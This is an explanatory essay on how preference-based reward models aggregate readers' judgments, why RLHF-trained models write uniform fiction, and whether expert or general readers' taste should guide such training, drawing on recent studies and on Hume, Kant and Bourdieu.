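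Procaccia and colleagues produced this kind of reversal with a real reward model. They used GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of judge, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. Trained on the original labels, the reward model scored romance highest on average. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, it scored art highest. A modified loss that gives near-copies less weight kept the scores roughly stable. The researchers built the example to show the problem and make no claim about how common it is.

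The problem is relevant to fiction because a policy under training tends to write similar stories. If most comparison stories are quiet domestic ghost stories, a new story's score depends mainly on how often it beats stories of that kind.

### When majorities win

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion. They observe that developers usually collect only one label per pair, so every recorded win rate is 0 or 1. If one output wins all its recorded comparisons, it has the most wins and gets the highest score. For the same reason, the reward model reproduces any ranking in which every output beats all those below it.

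But when each pair gets only one label, that label may not match what most people prefer. Suppose each pair of colors is labeled by a different person, chosen at random from the five. There is a 40% chance that the red-blue label goes to red, in which case red wins both its comparisons. Blue wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, each color wins once. Xiao and colleagues call the favorable result "largely incidental", since it depends on developers not being able to afford more labels.

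If developers do collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote first and training only on the winner. Blue would then beat both red and green. But voting exaggerates narrow wins. If 65% of readers prefer a story, it wins a vote of three readers 72% of the time and a vote of 51 readers about 99% of the time. With 51 readers, the score gap grows from 0.62 to more than 4, although readers are as divided as before.

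Real training also differs from an election because each judge sees only a few outputs, as Dai and Fleisig note. The reward model can score the rest only by giving similar texts similar scores. One label on each of a thousand similar pairs then has much the same effect as a thousand labels on one pair, so the model again averages the judges' preferences.

This sharing across texts can cause further problems. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies models that score a text by a weighted sum of its features. Changing one weight to fit some comparisons changes the score of every other text with that feature. Such a model can go against majorities even when every pair gets the same number of comparisons. It can also override a unanimous preference, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Modern reward models are far more flexible, but they still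 cannot score every text independently.

Sometimes no set of scores can match what most judges prefer. Suppose one reader ranks three stories A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these votes, A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The Bradley-Terry model's best fit gives all three stories the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

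A more capable reward model still has this problem, and may have it more often. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's error into two parts. One part comes from treating different texts as the same, and shrinks as the model learns finer distinctions. The other comes from preferences that no single score can fit, and can grow because finer distinctions reveal more circular preferences. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

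### Contested pairs, scored as if settled

If readers are evenly split between two outputs, a Bradley-Terry model trained on enough labels should give them nearly equal scores. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models built on Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, do this. It used two collections in which several people had judged each pair of responses. In 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, judges chose different winners and some preferences were more than slight.

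To find out why, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common, contributing to disagreement in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs in the two collections. Aesthetic taste contributed in 14% and 22%, as when judges disagreed about two recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". Errors in the responses contributed in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than carelessness. Their evidence shows that the judges had plausible reasons to disagree, but nobody repeated the comparisons, so some choices could still have been careless.

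Judges prefer longer answers on average, but individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be, so not all of them share this preference. A reward model that learns the average will favor longer answers even for people who want short ones.

The reward models scored the two responses in a pair almost as far apart when judges disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. One of the models learned to predict ratings on a five-point scale. Its ratings for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when judges agreed on a winner, 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most judges called the pair a tie.

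Some of this overconfidence comes from taking a majority vote before training. Training a Bradley-Terry model on every individual label instead lowered the probability it gave to the higher-scored output. In one collection, that probability fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where the judges agreed and from 66% to 58% on ties. But Zhang and colleagues report that contested pairs still looked much like agreed ones. Some newer models, such as the one in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), predict a spread of scores for each output to keep the disagreement visible.

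Asking judges to pick a winner can also hide their agreement that more than one response is acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three AI responses to a prompt was acceptable, without making them choose one. The prompts covered topics where culture, religion or region might matter. The paper's example of a question with two right answers is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

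Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority, so picking a single winner would discard a response that most judges had accepted. The response in one of the three positions won on only 14 prompts but was acceptable to a majority on 73.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, at least two responses would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The result shows that people accept many answers, but not that they do so for the cultural reasons Chua and colleagues propose. The written justifications are better evidence for that, because some describe coherent local or practical reasons. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model, which would have scored all three responses instead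 of keeping only the winner.

Their design can still record that a judge found several responses acceptable, or none, which a preference label cannot.

### What a score can mean

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Only the gaps between scores matter, so a score of zero does not separate good stories from bad ones. Scores for different prompts are not comparable either. Judges choose between two ghost stories or two sonnets, so their labels don't show whether a ghost story scoring 3 is better than a sonnet scoring 2.

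The score gap between two stories for the same prompt is more meaningful, but it has several possible causes. A gap of about 0.6 could mean that 65% of readers firmly prefer one story and 35% firmly prefer the other, that every reader slightly prefers the same story, or that every reader strongly prefers it but many of the labels are wrong. The higher-scoring story might just be 300 words longer. These cases call for different stories from the policy, but the score gap is the same in all of them.

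A story's score also depends on the stories it is compared with. A ghost story that beats most of an early policy's attempts may lose to most of a later policy's, so a reward model trained on fresh comparisons could score it much lower, even though neither the story nor its readers have changed. If the average score on the same prompts rises from 2 to 3, these judges would probably prefer the new stories to the old ones, about 73% of the time if the formula holds, but they might still not think any of the stories was good.

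## How does training turn a slight shared leaning into a uniform style?

A score gap of 0.2 between two ghost stories means that readers only slightly prefer one to the other. Yet a policy trained on that gap can end up writing almost only stories of the higher-scoring kind, because the ideal policy multiplies an output's starting probability by the factor $e^{r/\beta}$.

### From 55% to nearly every story

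Suppose the two stories in each pair are equally good except that one opens with a storm, and judges choose that one 55% of the time. The score gap that fits these choices is $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20. With $\beta = 0.05$, training multiplies the odds of a stormy opening by

$$e^{0.20/0.05} \approx 55$$

If the starting model opens one story in ten with a storm, the ideal policy opens 86% of its stories that way. With $\beta = 0.1$ the figure is 45%, and with $\beta = 1$ it is 12%. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on correcting for judges' biases, uses the same relation in reverse to measure a policy's tilt toward an attribute as $\beta$ times the change in the attribute's log-odds.

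A style is a set of such traits. Suppose ten of them each win 55% of comparisons, independently of one another, and each appears in half of the starting model's stories. About one in a thousand of the starting model's stories has all ten, but 84% of the ideal policy's stories do. Few judges would have seen that combination, because the stories they compared typically had about five of the traits.

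These figures are for the ideal policy, which real training only approximates. They also assume accurate labels, and inaccurate scores can make the problem worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which traced reward models' biases to their training data, suggests that standard training magnifies subtle quirks in the labels.

### The pull of familiar text

This can happen with any leaning that judges share, not just one about storms. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that judges share a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text, other things being equal. Its reasons come from psychology and include the mere exposure effect and people's tendency to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

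They represent the bias by adding a term to the score:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the output's real merit and $\epsilon$ is noise. The base model's probability for the text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stands in for familiarity, since a base model has learned what text usually looks like. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the formula for the ideal policy gives

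$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which exaggerates the base model's habits. If $\gamma$ is 3 and the base model would write one of two equally good stories twice as often as the other, the ideal policy writes it eight times as often. Equally good options are common in creative writing, and the ideal policy favors the more familiar ones.

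To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of AI responses that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They examined 6,874 pairs in which two responses to the same prompt had equal correctness ratings. The response to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07.

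These estimates cannot go directly into the formula for $\gamma$, because *Verbalized Sampling* measures familiarity as an average per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a response of 300 tokens, the whole-text $\alpha$ would be 300 times smaller, so with $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent would be about 1.04 instead of 12.4. The bias could still matter a good deal. If the estimate is on the Bradley-Terry scale, a response whose tokens are typically 1.4 times as probable gains about 0.20 points, as much as the stormy opening does.

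It is also unclear how much of this is bias. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and clear writing may well be easier to predict. So part of the preference that Zhang and colleagues attribute to familiarity could be a preference for good writing. In a second check, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. That check did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets.

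Verbalized sampling counters this uniformity by changing the prompt. In one example, a model asked five separate times for a joke about coffee gives the same one each time, about a coffee that files a police report because it got mugged. Verbalized sampling instead asks for five jokes along with the probability of each. This helps because the most likely set of answers includes several different jokes, even though the most likely single answer is the stock one.

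The method raised the average score for variety of meaning, where 100 is the maximum, from 22 to 35 for stories and from 30 to 63 for jokes. Human ratings of variety, on a four-point scale, rose from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. For jokes, most of the improvement came from asking for several at once, since a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93. For stories, a plain list scored only 2.76, so asking for probabilities accounted for nearly all the improvement. An AI judge found that the basic version lowered quality, more so in smaller models, though a version that had the model reason first raised quality in the larger ones.

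Since nobody retrained the models, the variety must still have been in them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found the same gap between what models can describe and what they produce, using prompts where every option should be equally likely. The models it tested could state the right distribution, but on separate requests they gave the same option more than 94% of the time.

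### How alike is AI writing?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that AI writing is uniform. They gave each model they tested 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, and collected 50 responses to each request. They used a program to convert each response into numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the responses were on a scale where 1 is the most similar. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as close, at 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

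Their leading example is a request for a metaphor about time. They report that responses from 25 models formed two groups, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object mainly to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used, which was the similarity of responses to *different* requests. That similarity is only 0.1 to 0.2, because any two descriptions of an iPhone case will resemble each other more than either resembles an essay on oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some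 real repetition remains, but much less than the first comparison implied.

The metaphors also formed one dominant group rather than two. Of the responses that Jiang and colleagues shared, from 43 models, 90% compared time to a river, only 3% compared it to weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. Time was also one of the least varied of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues' most serious objection is that nobody had asked people for metaphors about time. The river is an ancient image, and people might choose it just as often. They ran a small pilot to find out, but dropped it because they suspected most of the supposedly human answers came from AI.

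Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoids both problems. He gave 105 models 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", and counted exact matches. He then compared 20 categories with the first answers that American students gave in a study published in 2004, well before chatbots. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. *Oak* made up 95% of the models' trees and 31% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. When the models could pick any word, 46% of their answers were *serendipity*.

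The comparison is inexact because the students were listing as many examples as they could. One-word answers also show little about plot or voice. But students are a narrow sample of people, and a broader sample would probably have made the gap larger.

Asking a model for originality has a limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the measured variety, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. When Parikh asked 44 models for an *unusual* fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

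### Where the variety goes

If preference labels are the main cause, variety should fall when developers train on them. It often falls earlier. Before using preference labels, developers usually put a base model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after every stage for Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released each intermediate version. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 kinds of task. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety of meaning:

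| Version | Imitating examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the reasoning of only two other AI models, and lost most of its variety at that stage. The Instruct version started from the Think version's fine-tuned model and trained on examples from a wider range of sources. This restored about 40% of the lost variety on a typical task, so the Instruct version had more variety to lose when preference training began. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data, and has no built-in tendency to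 reduce it.

For stories, Karouzos and colleagues used prompts from the WritingPrompts forum. The base model's 16 attempts amounted to about seven distinct stories, and the finished models' to fewer than three. Their wording became more varied, however, with the Think version's score for vocabulary variety rising from 0.23 to 0.80. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so the lost variety included a lot of bad writing.

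Parikh found a similar pattern in three open model families. The imitation stage moved each one the most toward the answers that all models give, and later stages changed little. The base models already leaned that way. Among the popular answers in a category, they ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

Sometimes researchers can trace a habit to particular examples. Many characters in AI stories are named Elara or Elias, and Elias often lives near a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A preference among judges for the name Elias is an unlikely explanation.

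The rival account does not rule out preference labels as a cause, though. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training destroyed it. And when a model learns by imitating another company's assistant, that assistant may itself have gone through preference training. If that training amplified a leaning in the assistant, the model copying it would lose variety during imitation. The Olmo figures show at which stage of training a particular model lost its variety, but they can't rule out that human preferences had already narrowed the output of the models it imitated.

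### Do models come to like what they write?

A model that writes more predictably after training might also come to favor predictable writing when judging. Developers who used it to choose training examples or compare new models would then reinforce that style. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* by evaluating two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, as both writers and judges at each stage of training.

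Each of seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. To measure predictability, the researchers ran each story through a language model and recorded the probability it gave each next token. A story's surprise is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. The researchers measured surprise under the other family's base model to see whether the stories had become more predictable in general. They also subtracted the surprise under the family's own base model from the surprise under its fully trained model, to see whether training had made the family's writing more predictable to its own model.

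Every version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models cannot reliably follow instructions, so the researchers never asked for a written verdict. They showed each pair in both orders and read off the probability that the next token would name the first or the second story as better. They then estimated how much this probability depended on the difference in surprise, holding length fixed:

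| Version | Surprise, outside reader | Surprise, trained minus base reader | Judge's response to surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | +0.434 | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 fine-tuned | −9.2% | −0.121 | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 preference-trained | −7.0% | −0.567 | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.581 | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +0.243 | +0.024 |
| Zephyr fine-tuned | −24.9% | −0.139 | +0.023 |
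| Zephyr preference-trained | −24.0% | −0.325 | +0.076 |

Stories from both model families became more predictable with training. For the outside reader, almost all of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, as in the Olmo 3 results. Preference training made the stories slightly less predictable to that reader, which is not what a strong typicality bias would lead us to expect. Within each family, however, the stories became more predictable to the trained model at each stage, from base to fine-tuned to preference-trained, on all ten prompts. Part of this increase is automatic, because a model's own output is easy for it to predict. But the stories from OLMo-2's two middle versions also follow this order, even though neither version was used as a reader.

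The judges' preferences hardly changed. A negative number in the last column means a judge favors the more predictable story. OLMo-2's judges slightly favored predictable stories before any post-training, and their estimated preference had grown by less than one percentage point at the end. Zephyr's judges moved in the opposite direction.

The study used only ten prompts, so its estimates are uncertain. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate that their data are compatible with growth of up to 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. They reasonably call this small, but five points is the difference between an even split and the 55% preference for storms. If developers used such a judge to label training pairs, a leaning too small for this study to detect could still change a policy's style considerably.

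Other habits grew more clearly. When asked which story was *more creative*, the trained judges gave more weight to length and to which story came first. When the choice was between a story and the same words in random order, both base models usually chose the real story, but most trained judges did no better than chance. Zephyr's fine-tuned version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". Every version passed this test when asked which was *better*.

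The main experiment also has a flaw that its authors point out. Each pair set a story from one stage of training against a story from another, so a judge that seemed to like unpredictable stories might just have liked stories by a later or earlier version. A fairer test needs equally good stories by the same writer that differ only in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways of getting them from Zephyr:

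- They asked for a story with a probability below 10%, the kind of instruction that verbalized sampling uses. The stories came out no less predictable.
- They raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often. The stories became much less predictable, but one contradicted itself about whether a river existed.
- They picked the most and least predictable of Zephyr's ordinary stories. Two of the four less predictable ones that they read closely made little sense.

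The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. They never ran the judges on these pairs because a judge that chose the predictable story might have been right. The same doubt applies to the human typicality bias in HelpSteer, since preferring familiar text can be good judgment when the surprising text comes from a model that becomes incoherent. Both model families are small by current standards, and a stronger model might be able to surprise readers without confusing them.

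### A jar of laughter

Predictable writing can be showy, and readers come to recognize much AI fiction by its showiness. In the essay "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", the blogger Nostalgebraist examined the fiction of R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to Scott Alexander's discussion of the essay on Astral Codex Ten, Nostalgebraist borrowed the term "eyeball kick" from Allen Ginsberg for a flashy phrase that impresses the reader at once.

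One of the examples, from either R1 or an experimental OpenAI model, opens with a jar of someone's laughter breaking. A character named Eli "found the sound pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber". The laughter then seeps into the cracks and ferments. Each step turns something abstract into something you could touch, and each is vivid for a moment, but the images don't build on one another. The laughter is first a thing in a jar, then resin, then wine. By the end we know little about Eli or the friend who laughed, only that the summer was happy, which the story also states outright.

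Another writer, Coagulopath, listed devices that recur across models, including abstract nouns paired with concrete ones and images such as echoes, whispers and shadows. None of these is bad in itself. Alexander defends one of the quoted sentences as perfectly meaningful, and says such phrases grate only when they appear every three sentences.

Alexander suspects that the models learned easy tricks that win over raters who have little training in literature. This is a guess, since neither company has published enough about the training to confirm it. As a parallel, he cites a Kenyan writer who was accused of sounding like ChatGPT. The writer describes school essay exams that rewarded an opening proverb and impressive words throughout, so students avoided plain verbs like "walked". The essays came out much the same without any AI, which Alexander attributes to students under pressure writing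 for examiners whose own English was limited.

Typicality bias does not easily explain a jar of laughter, which few people would call familiar. Repetition explains it better. A judge who compares two stories sees the device once, when it may well improve the story. A policy that writes a million stories then uses it in most of them. Nobody asked the judge whether she would enjoy it for the hundredth time, and the reward model scores each story separately. The resulting style can therefore be tiresome even if every label is right about its own pair.

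A system can repeat itself less if it keeps track of what it has already written. Across 20 models and 44,782 stories, Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that banning overused character names made models overuse other names instead, and more than halved the share of names that were real. A program that counted the names used in earlier stories and steered the model toward others worked better, cutting the chance that two randomly chosen characters would share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

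### When readers get used to it

The explanation so far treats readers' tastes as fixed while the policy changes. But people now read a great deal of AI prose, and many write with AI's help. If this changes what they like, the next round of preference labels will reflect tastes that earlier models helped to form.

There is good evidence that AI changes what people write. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which story ideas from AI made individual stories seem more creative to readers but made different writers' stories more alike. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people who wrote argumentative essays with an AI assistant produced essays with less varied wording and ideas than people who wrote without one. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that people who brainstormed with a language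 model felt more productive even as their ideas converged. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports evidence from randomized trials that AI help can also change the views and judgments people express.

These experiments measure what people write while using the tool, so much of the sameness may be the model's own words. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of researchers' native languages in the abstracts of their English papers. The traces have weakened since chatbots arrived, and they weakened further when a language model rewrote the abstracts. The paper suggests that familiarity with AI text alone could also be changing how people write, but it did not test this.

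Speech can partly test whether people are only copying AI text, because they don't usually talk with an assistant editing each sentence. In 2024, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analyzed hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", more after its release. Some speakers may have read from scripts that AI had edited, and the study can't show that any one person picked up a word from a chatbot. But the finding makes it less likely that direct copying is the whole explanation.

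Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the general problem a name in 2020: performative prediction, in which a predictor changes what it predicts. A traffic app that forecasts a clear road may fill that road with cars. In their notation, using a model $\theta$ produces new data with a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on the model. The model is *performatively stable* if retraining on those data gives the same model back:

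$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta')\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one data point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles at a stable point if the data change only slightly when the model changes.

If readers respond more strongly, retraining can make a style swing in and out of use. Suppose readers grow tired of stormy openings, so that their leaning toward them is 0.20 minus 0.30 times the share of recent stories that open with a storm. The starting model uses storms in 10% of stories and $\beta$ is 0.05, as before. Retraining would leave the share unchanged at 38%, but it does not reach that point. The first trained policy opens 77% of its stories with a storm. Readers now lean against storms, so the next policy uses them in only 6%. Once storms are rare, readers favor them again,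 and the policy after that uses them in 81%. The share keeps swinging between high and low, driven by the same exponential that produced the uniform style.

If exposure instead makes people fonder of a style, as it did in Cutting's study of Impressionist paintings, readers' leaning toward storms would grow with each round, making the policy even less likely to try anything else. The reward model would also look increasingly accurate, because readers' preferences would have moved toward its scores. A stable point would therefore show only that the model fits the tastes it has helped to produce.

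None of these studies shows whether readers' tastes are shifting. They measured what people write and say, and a person can pick up "delve" without coming to prefer stories that contain it. A direct test would have readers compare the same pairs of stories before and after several months of reading AI prose, alongside a similar group who had read none. Finding that second group may be the hard part, given that Schaeffer and colleagues had trouble collecting metaphors that people had written themselves.

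## Whose judgment should count, experts' or general readers'?

Readers disagree about stories, and their tastes may shift with what they read, but this does not necessarily mean that no story is better than another. If stories differed only in how many people they pleased, a developer could hire any judges, because no group could be wrong.

David Hume answered a similar argument in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", though he accepted much of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Taste* explains that he distinguished sentiments from "determinations". A claim about the height of a tower is a determination, which can be wrong because the tower has an actual height. Pleasure in a poem is a sentiment, which refers to nothing beyond itself and so cannot be mistaken. Hume located beauty in the reader's mind, not in the poem. Yet he thought no sensible person would rank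 John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, as Milton's equal.

### Hume's judges

Hume proposed relying on people who perceive works well. Such a judge has good sense, a delicate feeling for detail, practice in the art, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. Few people have all five qualities, and for Hume the joint verdict of those who do is the standard of taste. They judge by noticing more rather than by applying rules, much as a person who walks closer to a distant figure can see that it is a stranger and not a friend.

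In *The Hope of Agreement*, Hansen and Adams retell a story that Hume took from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste a barrel of supposedly excellent wine. One complains that it tastes of iron and the other that it tastes of leather, and people ridicule them both. Then someone empties the barrel and finds an iron key on a leather thong at the bottom. Each man had noticed something real that the other had missed, so it can be worth combining good judges' opinions even when they disagree.

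In David Hume's story, two wine tasters who detect leather and iron are proved right when the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. A short story offers no such physical proof. The philosopher Stanley Cavell argued that even with wine, a critic is vindicated by "getting us to taste it there" rather than by finding the key. The critic does this by pointing out something in the work that other people can then experience for themselves. A preference label records only the expert's choice, so it leaves out what the expert could point to.

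Hume's account also looks circular. We learn which works are good by asking good judges, but we seem to recognize good judges by their liking for good works. Peter Kivy replied in 1967 that some marks of a good judge, such as good sense and lack of prejudice, can be recognized outside art. Practice is harder to assess without already knowing which works are good, because years of reading bad novels presumably wouldn't count. Hume also pointed to works that have pleased people in very different times and places, such as Homer's, and responding to those is a kind of test for a judge. But Cutting's study of Impressionist paintings suggests that a work's survival is imperfect evidence of its merit.

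Even Hume did not expect his judges to agree about everything. He wrote that a reader's favorite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and he saw no point in arguing about such differences.

### A demand or a prediction

Immanuel Kant, writing in 1790, thought that disagreement proved little about whether something is beautiful. A person who calls a sonnet beautiful "demands the same delight from others", in his words, even if experience suggests that they won't feel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* contrasts this with calling Canary wine pleasant, since a person who enjoys the wine need not think that someone who dislikes it is mistaken. On Kant's view, most people could therefore be wrong about whether the sonnet is beautiful.

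A reward model's scores only estimate how often readers of a certain kind will choose one story over another. Even perfectly accurate scores would not show whether those readers ought to choose that story. This would still be true if experts replaced general readers, because the scores would then predict only what experts choose.

The encyclopedia's entry also replies that people who say no judgment of taste is better than any other put their own judgments beyond criticism, while someone who believes in a right answer can admit to getting it wrong. The entry adds that these people tend to argue about music like everyone else. Both points fairly describe how people behave, but they don't show that there is a standard of taste.

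Hansen and Adams, following Cavell, defend a weaker version of Kant's idea, in which a person who praises a work *hopes* that others will come to share the response and is ready to give reasons. Their comic example is a 1997 radio sketch about a fictional rock critic who calls his book, which sorts bands into those that rock, rule or rot, the ultimate argument settler. When the host objects that the critic has heard none of Neil Young's albums from before 1989, the critic simply repeats his claim. A reward model's score also comes with no reasons that might win over a reader who disagrees.

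### Taste and class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a less flattering explanation of expert taste, tracing it to class and education. In *Distinction* (1979), he analyzed surveys of 1,217 people in France and found that preferences closely followed both. Many university teachers and artists named Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* among their favorite pieces, while hardly any manual workers did. *The Blue Danube* showed the reverse pattern. Bourdieu argued that children of educated families absorb approved tastes early, and that these tastes then signal rank. He also criticized Kant's view that a true judgment of beauty must be free of any interest in owning or using the thing. Bourdieu thought such detachment came most easily to people who had never had to worry about money.

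A taste can mark someone's class and still be perceptive, since an education that teaches people to admire Bach may also teach them to follow a fugue. But Bourdieu's argument makes agreement among experts weaker evidence of quality than developers might like. Experts who attended the same schools and read the same books may agree because of their shared training, and hiring more of them would produce more agreement without showing whether any had noticed something real.

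### Fifty authors and two kinds of reader

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared trained and general readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs, to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Cormac McCarthy and Sally Rooney. For each passage, the writer received 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage to recreate. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three leading models of 2024, received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs, each with a human and an AI version of the same passage.

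The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. They bought the books, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They then trained the model to reproduce each excerpt from its summary, and kept the passage it would later have to recreate out of the training data. The training was imitation only, with no preference labels. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human versions, making 90 more pairs.

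The 28 writers then served as judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers in the United States and Britain. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair without knowing where either passage came from. They gave 10,920 verdicts in all, some on which passage was better written and others on which came closer to the original author's style.

The researchers report their results as odds ratios, where a number above 1 favors the AI. These look more dramatic than the preferences behind them. The analysis counts each verdict twice, once for the winning passage and once for the losing one, and divides the AI passages' odds of winning by the human passages' odds. If the AI wins a share $p$ of verdicts, then

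$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 5.42 therefore means AI passages won 70% of the time. The trained readers' ratio of 0.13 means human passages won 73% of the time, a roughly threefold preference rather than the eightfold one the paper describes.

| AI text | Readers | Odds ratio, quality | AI wins, quality | Kappa, quality | AI wins, style |
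|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 29% |
| Prompted | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 | 80% |

When the models worked from instructions alone, the two groups preferred different writing. General readers rated GPT-4o highest of the three models, preferring it to the human writers in 62% of their judgments of quality. Trained readers preferred it in only 19%, the same rate as Gemini and far below Claude's 43%. A developer choosing between these models would pick GPT-4o based on general readers' judgments and Claude based on trained readers'.

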